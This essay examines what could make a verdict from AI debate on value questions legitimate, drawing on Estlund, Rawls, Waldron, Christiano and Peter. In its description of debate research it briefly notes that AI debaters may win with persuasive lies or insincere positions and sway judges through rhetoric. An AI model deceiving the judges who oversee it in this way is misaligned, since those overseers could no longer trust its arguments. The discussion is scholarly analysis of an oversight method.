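# Epistemic and pure proceduralism: what could make an AI verdict on values legitimate

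## What it means for a verdict to be legitimate

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a human or AI judge picks the winner. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to answer unaided. Most tests since then have used questions with known answers. Value questions, meaning questions about what is good, right or fair, have no agreed answers. If a debate produces a verdict on one, it is not obvious why anyone who thinks the verdict is wrong should accept it.

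Political philosophers have long asked what makes the verdicts of elections, courts and legislatures legitimate. Epistemic proceduralists hold that a verdict is legitimate because it comes from a generally acceptable procedure that tends to produce correct answers. Pure proceduralists think a fair procedure is enough. The main rival to both views is instrumentalism, which holds that only the quality of a procedure's results justifies it.

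*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), a mathematical study of AI debate, includes among its example questions which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. Suppose a government puts that question to a debate. The first policy admits more workers, the second reunites more families, and the judge picks the first. People who favoured the second may think the judge gave too little weight to family life, and nobody can show them an answer key that proves them wrong. Why should they accept the judge's decision?

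### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the simplest version as a game with five steps:

1. Both AI systems receive the question.
2. Each states an answer (the two answers may be the same).
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing.
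5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each system tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The reward in the last step is a training signal. The systems play this game against copies of themselves many times, and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the answer from step two.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only a single line of attack and reply, not every consideration for and against the two places. But if both sides chose their strongest move at each turn, the outcome of that line is evidence about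 all the lines they left out, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better.

A theorem gives this some mathematical backing. Let H be a fast algorithm standing in for the judge. If one system proposes x and H checks it, the pair can settle any question of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) holds?", which covers the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent then replies with y, the question becomes whether there is an x such that H(q, x, y) holds for every y. With a number of turns that grows polynomially with the size of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which computer scientists believe is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues describe this only as an analogy. The theorem also lets the designer choose, for each problem,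 a judge H that fits the right answers. This matters a good deal for values, because nobody can choose a judge for the immigration question that way without first settling the question.

With real judges, the case for debate depends on the 2018 paper's central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, honesty should be the winning strategy, and training should produce honest systems. The paper presents the claim as empirical, so it may be true in some settings and false in others. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) restates the claim and reports that rhetoric can sway human judges even when the other side can respond.

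Researchers have also changed the rules of debate in ways that affect what a verdict means. In the original design, a system that finds its opponent's answer better can give the same answer, so no one has to lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instead assigns each debater a side for three rounds and forbids it to concede. A debater under those rules argues as an advocate would, so its arguments don't show which answer it would give if free to choose.

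### What a value question takes away

Researchers usually test debate on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs reveal six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program that could not see the rest. The judge was 88.9% accurate, compared with 59.4% when it saw random pixels. They could calculate these percentages because every image came with a label. More recent work, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), is also limited to domains where someone can verify the answer.

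Kovařík and Carey make the dependence explicit with a function, τ, that measures how far an answer is from the truth. The error of a debate is the value of τ for the winning answer, and a debate is "truth-promoting" if that error is zero whenever both sides play optimally. Anyone can compute τ for a set of algebraic equations, but applying the model to the immigration question means assuming that τ has a value no one can determine. Kovařík and Carey warn that on questions like this one a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

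In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion, and had models debate the 145 on which the models' stances stayed the same when the questions were reworded. The questions had no labelled correct answers, so they could not compute the judge's accuracy and instead measured persuasiveness by counting how often the judge chose a given debater's answer. For the same reason, they redefined lying as defending a position that the debater had not held when they questioned it beforehand.

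That is a reasonable definition, but it changes the 2018 hypothesis. The original, if true, means that false answers tend to lose, whereas the revised version means that insincere answers do, and a debater can sincerely hold a mistaken view of what is fair. Irving and colleagues shared some of this worry. They remarked that it is easy to believe debate works for telling cats from dogs while doubting that it works for complex moral questions, and they asked whether argument would move judges away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. The accompanying OpenAI announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), also listed debates over value-laden questions among the things still to test.

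### Correct, legitimate, authoritative, believed legitimate

Someone who complains about the immigration verdict might be making any of several complaints, and people easily run them together.

The first complaint is that the verdict is incorrect because the policy it favours is not the more beneficial one. It appeals to a procedure-independent standard, a standard of correctness that holds whatever the procedure decides. David Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, points out that such a standard need only be independent of the procedure that actually produced the answer. "The policy that everyone would agree on after an ideal discussion" qualifies, because a real debate can fail to match it. A lack of agreement on the correct answer also does not show that there is none. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, uses a minimal notion of moral truth, on which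 if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Someone who denies even this would have trouble complaining that a verdict had treated them unjustly.

For Estlund, a state's command is legitimate if the process that produced it makes it morally permissible for the state to issue and enforce it. Applied to AI debate, this means a verdict is legitimate if people may impose it on everyone concerned, including those who disagree. Estlund distinguishes legitimacy from authority, which is the power to create a duty to comply. In his tax example, the state lacks authority over you if its demand does nothing to make you morally required to pay, and it acts illegitimately if it jails you for refusing when doing so would be wrong. One can exist without the other. If you owe a friend help with cleaning a garage, for example, the friend's instructions may bind you, but the friend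 may not use force. Peter's *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (2008) does not separate the two in this way. It defines legitimacy as the conditions under which a democratic decision has binding force, which includes much of what Estlund means by authority.

Being correct does not give someone authority. Estlund calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy, and objects to it in a later overview, *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" AI debate invites this fallacy more than most procedures do, because its purpose is to get good answers from systems that know more than the judge. If the winning system understands labour markets better than any official, that is a reason to listen to it, but it does not settle who may decide how much family life is worth.

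Finally, legitimacy can refer to people's beliefs about political authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* entry distinguishes this descriptive concept, familiar from the sociologist Max Weber, from the moral one. Surveys can measure these beliefs, but people can be mistaken, and might trust a rigged debate or reject an honest one. If a poll found that four in five people accepted the immigration verdict, that would establish its perceived legitimacy but not its moral legitimacy.

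### Trials, bets and slices of cake

The kind of procedure that produced a verdict determines whether the verdict's legitimacy depends on its accuracy. The standard classification comes from *A Theory of Justice*, in which the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguished three kinds of procedural justice.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. Assuming that equal slices are fair, one person cuts the cake and takes the last slice. That person will cut equally, since any larger slice would go to someone else. The standard of fair division comes before the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls thought perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

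A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has a prior standard, that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no feasible set of rules always achieves this. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person. We can call that a miscarriage of justice only because we have a standard that the trial failed to meet.

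Pure procedural justice has no prior standard for judging the outcome. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets in which the players join voluntarily, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero. Whatever distribution of cash they end up with is fair, or at least not unfair, and there is no other distribution that the betting should have produced. Rawls added that the players must actually make the bets. Nearly any distribution of money could have come about through fair gambling, so if the mere possibility were enough, nearly any distribution would count as fair.

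Rawls distinguished perfect, imperfect and pure procedures for distributing goods in a society. Peter applies the same distinctions to the legitimacy of decisions, classing Estlund's epistemic proceduralism as imperfect and her own view as pure. Nobody has found a perfect procedure for questions of value, one that guarantees the right answer as leaving the last slice to whoever cuts the cake guarantees equal shares. Much of the dispute is therefore over whether a verdict on immigration policy is more like a trial verdict, which can be wrong even if the procedure was followed, or the result of a fair bet, which is fair because the procedure was followed.

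Whether a debate is treated as a trial or a bet affects how one would design it, including who speaks last. If a debate is like a trial, giving one side the last word is a defect to the extent that it helps the worse answer win. If it is like a bet, the last word is a defect because it gives one side an opportunity the other lacks, even if accuracy does not suffer. The trial model also requires evidence that the procedure tends to get things right. The bet model instead requires an account of what makes the procedure fair, and there the analogy is weaker than it looks, because gamblers choose to play, while most people subject to an immigration policy never agreed to let two AI systems argue about it.

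Rawls's condition that the procedure must actually be carried out matters for a system trained by debate, because the system can answer a question without any debate taking place. On the bet model, such an answer gains no fairness from the procedure, because nobody went through it. On the trial model, there might still be some reason to accept the answer if training had made the system's answers reliable.

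People who design debates seem to favor the trial as a model. Irving and colleagues cite legal argument as a useful analogy, and Carro and colleagues compare the setup to a judicial process. But a court usually tries to find out what happened, and the point in dispute is whether questions of value are like that. The outcome-only view also belongs with the trial. Rawls observes that a utilitarian, who judges every arrangement by the net satisfaction it produces, has an independent standard and treats institutions as more or less imperfect means of meeting it. Unlike epistemic proceduralism, this view gives the procedure no weight apart from its results.

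### Why correctness alone is not enough

If there is a right answer, one might hold that a verdict is legitimate if and only if it is correct, whatever procedure produced it. Estlund calls this a correctness theory of legitimacy and attributes it to Rousseau. Rousseau thought that a properly conducted vote discovers the general will, meaning whatever is common to the wills of all citizens, and that a citizen who loses the vote should conclude that he was mistaken about it. Unlike the outcome-only view, which judges a procedure by its overall results, a correctness theory judges each verdict separately.

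If only correct verdicts are legitimate, the losers, who think the verdict is wrong, must also think that no one may enforce it. Estlund notes in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that after a majority vote nearly half the voters could be in this position. Every losing party could then ignore any verdict it thought wrong, so the procedure would not settle the disagreement that led the parties to use it.

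A defender of the correctness theory can reply that thinking a verdict illegitimate does not make it so, and that losers who are wrong are evading a real obligation. Estlund concedes that the threat of instability does not refute this. His deeper objection is that many of the losers are reasoning in good faith, and that coercing them must be justified on grounds it would be unreasonable to reject. The verdict's correctness cannot be such a ground, because they reasonably dispute it. The objection depends heavily on this requirement, and someone who rejects it could keep the correctness theory. But the theory would be of little use on value questions, because without an answer key no one could establish to the other side's satisfaction which verdicts were legitimate.

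Estlund uses a thought experiment to test whether people must defer to a very accurate procedure. Suppose you have a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on which you have no strong opinion, and you accept that 999 of the statements are true. You cut the deck and read that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks you could consistently grant that the card is almost certainly right and still decline to adopt its judgment, even though this attitude would be odd about a matter of fact. This is debatable, since a person who really accepts the odds seems to have a strong reason to believe the card. But Estlund needs only the weaker claim that reasonable people may refuse to defer in this way, and adopting an AI judge's verdicts because of its excellent record would require the same kind of deference. A theory that separates legitimacy from correctness does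 not require this deference. The people who wanted the second immigration policy can still believe that the judge got it wrong and accept that the government may carry out the first, much as people accept a jury's verdict they would not have reached themselves.

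## Epistemic proceduralism: the procedure must tend to be right

Estlund developed epistemic proceduralism to explain the force of democratic laws. He asks why people should comply with a verdict they think is wrong when nobody can prove to them that it is right. People who lose the AI debate on immigration face much the same question. Estlund argues that the fairness of the procedure cannot be the whole answer.

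### Why not flip a coin?

Estlund argues that fairness is not all that matters in a vote. If a vote's only merit were giving every adult an equal chance to influence the outcome, a coin flip would do just as well, since everyone has the same zero chance of changing its result, and it costs much less. He imagines keeping politics as it is but replacing the vote at every stage, including the final election or referendum, with a random draw. If only fairness mattered, this should be just as good as democracy, and he thinks that is impossible to accept. Pure proceduralists reply that voting is fair in a way that coin flips are not. Estlund thinks we want a procedure to take account of people's views because we expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

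In his 1997 essay, Estlund describes a second lottery to address the possibility that the coin is objectionable only because it skips the discussion. Everyone argues on equal terms, and then a random draw picks among all the options that still have at least one supporter, so no option suffers for being unpopular. An AI debate could likewise let both systems take their full turns and then use a coin flip instead of a judge. If that seems absurd, it is presumably because the arguments ought to affect the result. And if we say that better arguments ought to affect it more, we are already using a standard of better and worse that the procedure did not create.

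This argument appeals to intuition about cases, which could have other explanations. Perhaps we want the outcome to depend on what people think, whether or not they tend to be right. The same essay describes another lottery, "Queen for a Day", that helps to separate the two ideas. A randomly chosen voter makes each decision, so the outcome does depend on someone's opinion, and if most voters do better than chance, the lottery will too. Estlund says he knows of no strong moral argument against it compared with ordinary voting, and he would be prepared to recommend it if it turned out to be more accurate than majority rule. Anyone who would still object has some reason to think that votes and lotteries differ in more than accuracy.

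### The jailer and the convict

The positive model for the view is a jury trial. When a properly conducted trial ends in a conviction, the jailer has a moral duty not to let the convict go. After an acquittal, everyone else has a duty not to punish the defendant privately. Estlund assumes that, within limits, neither duty depends on the jury being right. Otherwise a jailer who believed a prisoner was innocent should open the cell, and a vigilante who was sure of a defendant's guilt could ignore the acquittal.

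But suppose that trials kept all their ceremony and reached their verdicts at random. The jailer would then seem to have no reason to heed them. Real trials have some tendency to convict only the guilty because they involve evidence, testimony, cross-examination, equality between the two sides and deliberation by a group. So the force of a verdict depends on the accuracy of the procedure, but not on whether that particular verdict is correct.

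Generalising from juries, we can state the view as a set of conditions. A verdict is legitimate and has authority, within limits, if:

1. it comes from a properly conducted procedure P;
2. P is acceptable to all qualified points of view;
3. P does better than chance at reaching correct verdicts;
4. P is the most accurate of the procedures that meet the second condition.

P must be accurate, and people with any qualified point of view must be able to recognise that it is. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, Estlund (2011) sets a deliberately vague standard, which is that P should be accurate about what a society, as such, ought morally to do.

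Real procedures can fail to beat chance. *Re-Reading Estlund* (Cerovac 2021), a defence of epistemic proceduralism, gives the example of laws about race in Nazi Germany. When prejudice and propaganda shape most people's opinions, a coin flip would decide such questions better than a majority vote.

The fourth condition compares a procedure with its alternatives. An AI debate on immigration could do better than chance and still fail the condition if an ordinary parliamentary vote were equally acceptable and more accurate. Estlund's wording is "the best", which seems too strict if taken literally. Few people think a jailer may release prisoners because a slightly better rule of evidence was available, so a procedure that came close to the best might be good enough.

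The role of fairness in the theory has changed. In the 1997 version, Cerovac explains, one first discards the unfair procedures and then chooses the most accurate of the rest. In the later version, the procedure must be one that all qualified citizens would accept. They would like the most accurate procedure, but they disagree about who knows best, so they settle for procedures that give everyone equal influence. This is also how the view avoids epistocracy, or rule by those who know best.

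### Whose objections count

If a procedure had to be acceptable to everyone, probably none would pass. Estlund sees no reason why an objection from someone "crazy or vicious" should defeat a justification that everyone else can accept. He calls the points of view whose objections count "qualified". People who believe that their race has a right to rule others, or who just want power over others, do not hold qualified views on those matters. The test excludes only objections that depend on such views, so a racist's objection to a parking rule could presumably still count.

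A mistaken point of view can still be qualified. Even if the pope knew God's will directly, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because their rejection of the doctrine would still be qualified. In the immigration case, someone who gives family life too much weight is still entitled to a justification they can accept. But being reasonable in the everyday sense is not enough to qualify a view. Estlund points out that people who were reasonable in that sense disagreed about racial and sexual equality not long ago.

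The requirement also covers objections that nobody currently holds, if someone with a qualified view could hold them. People change their minds, and he doesn't think we should hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification they accepted in college. So even if every citizen now approved of using AI debates to settle immigration policy, their approval would not by itself satisfy the second condition.

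Several critics, including the philosophers David Copp and Gerald Gaus, object that Estlund's theory depends heavily on this requirement but gives it very little support. Estlund largely concedes the point. He rebuts objections to the requirement but offers no conclusive argument for it, and he has no general account of what counts as qualified. He calls the requirement a "provisional leap", meaning an assumption worth exploring because it has some appeal, survives the obvious objections and leads to a promising theory. He compares it to Darwin's theory, which was worth pursuing even though Darwin had no good evidence for any particular mechanism of inheritance. He adds that a premise is no more likely to be true because it would make for a good theory.

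This seems a fair defence of a research programme but a weaker defence of a practice. Anyone who wants to enforce AI verdicts now, on people who reject them, needs the requirement, or something like it, to be true and not just interesting.

Copp has a sharper objection. The requirement applies to itself, so if a qualified point of view could reject it, nobody may use it to justify coercion. Copp rejects it. The requirement can therefore be used only if Copp's view is disqualified, and disqualifying that view seems like just a convenient way to save the theory.

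Estlund accepts that the theory would be in serious trouble if qualified views could reject the requirement. He replies that whether people are qualified depends partly on their views about who is qualified. He imagines Mary, who holds decent views about most things but thinks that we never owe mistaken people a justification they can accept. Her view is plausibly disqualified, and not merely because the theory needs it to be. He then argues more generally that a qualified view must be correct on matters this central to justification, and so must accept the requirement.

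The example of Mary is convincing, but the extension is less so. Copp favours a somewhat weaker principle, which requires only that the justification be acceptable to every qualified view that people actually hold. This is still far from the view that we owe mistaken people nothing. Estlund claims only that his reply is not ad hoc, and does not regard it as a compelling argument for the requirement.

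### Complying without believing

Suppose a democratic legislature, after ample debate, passes a tax law that charges you more than is just. The other side heard your objections but answered them badly, and you are right. Estlund holds that the law is still legitimate and binding on you, partly because everyone can recognise that the procedure has some tendency to get things right. You have a moral reason to pay, but not much reason to change your mind about the tax.

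A small calculation shows how much these reasons can differ. Suppose you are 90% sure that the second immigration policy is better, but a procedure that you know picks the better of two policies 60% of the time picks the first. If you treat the verdict as independent evidence, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, lowers your confidence only to about 86%. You can reasonably still think the verdict was wrong. Whether you should comply with it is a separate question, just as the jailer's duty does not depend on the jailer's opinion of each prisoner.

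The separation is harder to maintain when the procedure is very accurate. If the same verdict came from a procedure that was right 99% of the time, your confidence should fall to about 8%. You could then keep your opinion only by declining to treat accuracy as a reason for moral belief, which is the attitude that the deck of 1,000 cards was supposed to make plausible. Estlund doesn't need to rely on that attitude so heavily for ordinary democracy, because he claims only modest accuracy for it and doubts that Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies near-infallible majorities, applies to real votes. The separation would be harder to defend for an AI judge with an excellent record.

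In 1997 Estlund admitted that he knew of no widely accepted moral principle that would make a mistaken verdict binding, and argued by extension from simpler cases. When people merely have competing interests, a fair procedure can give them reason to accept a result that goes against their own. When the question has better and worse answers, counting interests is the wrong way to decide it. We need a procedure that is impartial between people's opinions and also applies some intelligence to the question. He suggests thinking of its verdict as the public's view of what is right. An individual with reasonably sound judgment ought to do what seems right to them, even when they are mistaken, and the same might be true of the public.

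Estlund assumes that the unjust tax still leaves you able to live a decent life. He accepts that some laws are too unjust to bind anyone, but he does not try to say how unjust a law must be for that. Even a verdict that does bind creates only a defeasible duty, meaning one that weightier moral reasons can override.

### Consent that nobody gave

According to a traditional theory, you are under an authority only if you have consented to it. But hardly anyone has consented to their government, which William Edmundson (2011) calls the "problem of massive nonconsent". Locke thought that people consent by enjoying the benefits of the state, but Estlund replies that you cannot consent to something without realising it. Edmundson argues that no consent theory can overcome the problem.

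Estlund's solution, which he calls normative consent, starts from an asymmetry. Everyone agrees that consent is sometimes null. If I agree to lend you my car because you are threatening to kill me, my agreement gives you no right to it. But consent theorists treat a refusal to consent as always effective, however bad the reasons for it. Why shouldn't a refusal be null too, if it is wrong to refuse? The argument in Estlund's 2011 reply then runs roughly as follows:

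1. If a person consented to a certain authority, they would be under it.
2. If it would be wrong to refuse, a refusal is null, and the person is under the authority as if they had consented.
3. People whom nobody asked are in the same position, because refusing would not have freed them anyway.
4. It would be wrong to refuse the authority of a suitably accurate democracy.
5. So its citizens are under its authority, whether or not they have consented.

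Accuracy first matters at the fourth step. Cerovac gives the example of an injured man in the street. If you have a duty to help him, and the best way is to follow the instructions of a physician who is there, you have a strong moral reason to put yourself under the physician's direction. Estlund makes a similar claim about a society with no criminal justice system where somebody proposes jury trials. It would be wrong not to consent, largely because everyone can see that the trials would be reasonably accurate.

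Henry Richardson, another critic, asks why citizens of a functioning democracy would have to promise anything, given that most people already obey the law for other reasons. Estlund answers that people comply less than they would if they believed that the law had authority. To indicate the stakes, he cites the US tax authority's estimate that domestic tax evasion cost $353 billion in 2001. If this shortfall in compliance does enough harm, each person ought to help reduce it by promising to obey. The argument assumes that many lawbreakers think they are doing nothing wrong and would think otherwise if they had promised, which Estlund offers as a conjecture.

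The fourth step looks difficult for AI debate. In the street, nobody else is available to direct the rescue, but a country settling its immigration policy already has a legislature, and it is not obvious that a citizen would be wrong to prefer the legislature to the debate. Somebody would have to show that the debate does an important job that existing procedures don't do or do noticeably worse.

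Critics have also tested the second step with cases. In one of Edmundson's, as Estlund reports it, a destitute person asks a wealthy passer-by for $5 to buy food. The passer-by refuses, which is very wrong. If wrongful refusals are null, it seems we should treat the money as though the passer-by had given it.

Estlund says no, because authority differs from permission. Treating the money as given would permit the poor person to do things to the wealthy one, such as physically keeping the bill from them. Normative consent only lets someone create duties by issuing commands. It never permits anyone to do anything to anyone else, so it could never make sex permissible without actual consent. This reply blocks the most alarming implications. Still, a critic could ask why it should be so much easier to come under a duty to hand over $5 on command than to lose the $5, particularly when the authority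 is the power to tax.

The reply also implies that normative consent can give a verdict authority but not legitimacy, as Estlund (2009) emphasises in *Reply to Commentators*. Permission to enforce a verdict must come directly from the procedure's acceptability and accuracy. A person could therefore have a duty to go along with the immigration verdict even if nobody were entitled to force them.

In another of Edmundson's examples, a man nicknamed Foghorn starts shouting orders after a plane crash. Because his voice carries, the passengers ought to act together by following him. Estlund denies that Foghorn has authority, since his position lapses as soon as he points people in the wrong direction. Authority, however, survives errors that are not too great. An AI system that people ought to follow only while it gets things right would be in Foghorn's position rather than the jury's.

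Other critics think the appeal to consent is unnecessary. If certain facts make it wrong to refuse consent, perhaps those facts create the authority by themselves. Gopal Sreenivasan makes this objection, and Judith Thomson made a similar one about hypothetical consent in general. In *Normative Consent and Authority*, a later chapter, Estlund answers that an explanation does not become redundant just because it has a further explanation itself. In the earlier *Reply to Commentators*, he also complained that Sreenivasan never says how the facts would create authority directly, but he conceded that if they did, the rest of his theory would survive, since an accurate democracy would still have authority. So the objection threatens his explanation of authority more than his conclusion about who has it.

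It also casts doubt on the idea that normative consent respects people's wills. In 2009 Estlund considered this link to the will the theory's main advantage. In the later chapter he is less sure. He compares the link to claiming that your appetite favours a sandwich because you would have eaten one had you done what morality required, which is a fact about your duty and little evidence about your appetite. He thinks normative consent could have moral force even without the link.

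### Ideal discussions and real ones

Biale and Liveriero (2017), in *A multidimensional account of democratic legitimacy*, object that the view idealises deliberation. People never have all the evidence, and they judge what they have by their other beliefs and by different standards of reasoning. Nobody can finally establish whose standards are right. Under these conditions, they argue, it is extremely unrealistic to expect a procedure to do better than chance while respecting the opinions of minorities, even if correct answers exist. For them, the epistemic value of deliberation lies in the exchange of reasons between people who treat one another as equals in judgment, not in its results.

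Estlund had addressed the general charge some years before, arguing that a standard isn't wrong just because people are unlikely to meet it. Something can be easy and still very unlikely, such as dancing like a chicken in front of your boss. Moral philosophers don't relax the rules about lying just because people lie a lot, and Estlund thinks that political philosophers who lower their standards for this kind of reason suffer from "utopophobia". He also uses the ideal discussion, in which everyone has equal time and power and addresses the common good, to judge the results of real discussions, not as a model for how to conduct them. If one side threatens violence, a counter-threat may bring the result closer to that of an ideal discussion than continued polite argument would, even though it makes the real discussion less like the ideal one.

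These replies count against the claim that the standard must be false because it is demanding. But verdicts then have this kind of authority only where people actually meet the standard. If real voters are mostly selfish and uninformed, the theory implies that their laws lack it. Gaus also objects that Estlund gives no systematic account of why discussion should make people's judgments more accurate. Estlund agrees and calls this another provisional leap.

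Biale and Liveriero also argue that the accuracy standard collapses into the acceptability test because qualified people disagree about which outcomes are good. On their view, we can't claim that democracy tends to reach correct verdicts, only that it tends to reach ones that reasonable people believe are correct. The jury example suggests an answer, since whether Alf robbed Betty doesn't depend on whether people agree that he did. As Cerovac says, a trial cannot settle whether Alf really robbed Betty, only how the rest of us should treat them.

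That answers the objection if it is about what correctness is, but it leaves the problem of finding evidence that the procedure tends to be right. We sometimes learn that a jury was wrong, for instance because somebody else confesses. With value questions, people who disagree about the right verdicts cannot agree on how often the procedure has been right.

In 1997 Estlund tried to avoid this problem by pointing to features of a procedure that anyone can recognise without first deciding who is morally wise. For example, every adult may take part, and participants sincerely address justice rather than their own advantage, judge arguments regardless of who makes them, and bring varied experience of life. He did not claim that these features were enough. Yuval Eylon later objected that a majority might share damaging biases that nobody has identified. Estlund replies that oppressed groups have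 often gained ground over time under majority rule, with help from people outside the group, and that his theory concerns voters who aim at the common good. But when he asks whether one could still reasonably doubt that democratic politics does better than random selection, he answers, "I'm not sure." An AI judge has no comparable history, so it would be at least as hard to dismiss the worry that its training had left it with undetected biases.

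## Pure proceduralism: a fair procedure is enough

Epistemic proceduralists need evidence that a procedure tends to reach the right answers, and such evidence is hard to find on value questions. Pure proceduralists think we can do without it if the procedure is fair. Two of the best arguments for pure proceduralism come from philosophers who do not quite hold it, since they also give some weight to outcomes.

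### Every answer key takes a side

The case for pure proceduralism starts from reasonable pluralism, the lasting disagreement about values among people who reason well and in good faith. Suppose someone wants to certify AI debate as accurate on immigration questions. They collect past questions, write down the answers they consider right, and count how often the judge agreed. A judge who favours admitting workers will score well if those answers give most weight to economic gains, and badly if they give more weight to keeping families together. Either way, the certificate rests on a view that one party rejects, so that party has no more reason to accept the certificate than to accept the verdict.

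Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, makes this kind of argument about courts that can strike down legislation. People disagree about which laws violate rights, so a rule that a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights restarts the disagreement that made them want a procedure. Waldron concludes that people on both sides should be able to accept the reasons for adopting a procedure.

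This argument does not depend on scepticism about values. Waldron allows that there may be a truth about abortion or hate speech, and assumes only that people can reasonably disagree about what it is.

We could try to certify a procedure without writing down any answers, by looking at general features of the people who decide and choosing the procedure most likely to find the truth about rights. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz points out that people tend to judge badly when their own interests are at stake, and we can know this without knowing the right answer in any particular case. Estlund's list of features that anyone can recognise was a similar attempt.

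Waldron takes such reasons seriously but finds that they can support either side. Raz himself grants that people with nothing at stake may not try hard to find out what is just, or may not understand the situation of those affected. A judge with no relatives abroad is less partial about family reunion but also knows less about being separated from a family. Whether partiality or ignorance does more damage depends partly on how much separation matters, which is the question in dispute.

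The argument from pluralism is strong against certifying a procedure by its track record, but weaker against certifying it by its general features. Anyone would count it as a defect if a judge took bribes or read only half the arguments, whatever their values. Pluralism makes neutral evidence of accuracy scarce, but does not rule it out.

### What to tell the person who lost

Waldron thinks the problem of legitimacy arises because we need to act together on some questions while we still disagree about them. A government has to admit some immigrants and turn others away, for example, whereas people can leave the meaning of *Hamlet* unsettled forever.

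Waldron imagines a citizen who thinks a new law is wrong and asks why she should put up with it. Its supporters may fail to persuade her that the law is right, even if she understands their arguments. They can still tell her how the decision was reached. She is then likely to ask why those people made the decision and she didn't, and why the ones who agreed with her didn't get more weight. If a legislature of about five hundred members passed the law, its supporters can answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the members. They can add that the members decided by majority rule, which Waldron says gives each opinion the greatest weight compatible with giving equal weight to all.

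Waldron calls considerations of this kind process-related reasons, and they can hold even when somebody else would decide better. A mother on a bus has the right to decide whether to discipline her child, even though another passenger may have sounder views about it. Waldron objects to treating political participation merely as a useful way to make people feel included, which reminds him of a headmaster noting the advantages of a school council. If others shut someone out of a decision that binds her, she can complain that they have wronged her, whatever the effect on her feelings.

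Waldron's view stops short of pure proceduralism. He notes that democracies keep children from voting, and often require a second chamber's agreement, partly to get better decisions, and he describes the result as something like imperfect procedural justice. He chooses between courts and legislatures on grounds of fairness because the evidence about which of them decides better is inconclusive. If one procedure were much more accurate, and people on all sides could see that, his argument would allow its accuracy to count. He also assumes a society whose institutions are in reasonably good order and whose members mostly care about rights.

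### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano's argument gives equality a more central place. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, summarises it roughly as follows:

1. Justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally.
2. People disagree about which laws would do that.
3. People have a fundamental interest in having others respect their judgment about justice when they disagree.
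4. So a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see.
5. When the laws themselves are in dispute, an equal say in making them is something everyone can see.

Christiano calls the requirement in the fourth step public equality. He thinks democratic decision-making is just in itself, and not merely useful, because it is one way of meeting that requirement.

Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, emphasises that people's limited experience also skews their judgment. If one group decides for everyone, the rest have good reason to suspect that their interests count for less, even if the group means well. He makes the same objection to giving extra votes to the most competent, because any standard for picking them would be partisan.

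In *Debate*, a discussion of Christiano's book, Estlund (2009) replies that unequal votes express unequal concern only if people believe that unequal concern is the reason for them. Suppose a country gives graduates a second vote because it thinks they are better at working out what would serve everyone equally. A non-graduate might disagree without concluding that the country cares less about her. Estlund is right that these are different messages, but someone with one vote cannot easily check which one the country meant, and public equality was supposed to remove that kind of doubt.

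Christiano says that his view "has nothing to do with" pure procedural justice. Citizens should use the process to pursue what they think is just, and equality constrains how they do it. Outcomes also limit the authority of the process, since an assembly's decision does not bind anyone if it clearly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights. His example is a legislature that forbids one innocent citizen to vote in an election or two. He suggests that democracy could be valuable in itself but only under certain conditions, much as pleasure is usually good in itself but a sadist's pleasure may not be.

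A pure proceduralist could accept part of this. A majority decision that takes away someone's right to vote destroys the equality that made the procedure fair, so we can condemn it without appealing to a standard outside the procedure. It is harder to see how the fairness of a voting procedure could by itself support freedom of conscience or a minimum income, which Christiano also derives from public equality.

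### Fabienne Peter's version

Peter holds a pure view, which she calls pure epistemic proceduralism. It is easily confused with Estlund's epistemic proceduralism. Both concern what people learn from a procedure, but in Peter's version a decision is legitimate if it results from deliberation under conditions of political and epistemic fairness, whether or not that deliberation tends to reach correct answers.

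Peter begins by arguing against the outcome-only view. One of her arguments, about respect, uses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between well-being and agency. People are agents because they form and pursue goals, some of which have nothing to do with their own well-being. A planner might find the immigration policy that is best for everyone's well-being and still treat people as passive recipients, because they had no part in deciding what counted as good for them. She concludes that respecting people who disagree about values means letting them take part in evaluating the options, and that this is part of what makes a decision legitimate.

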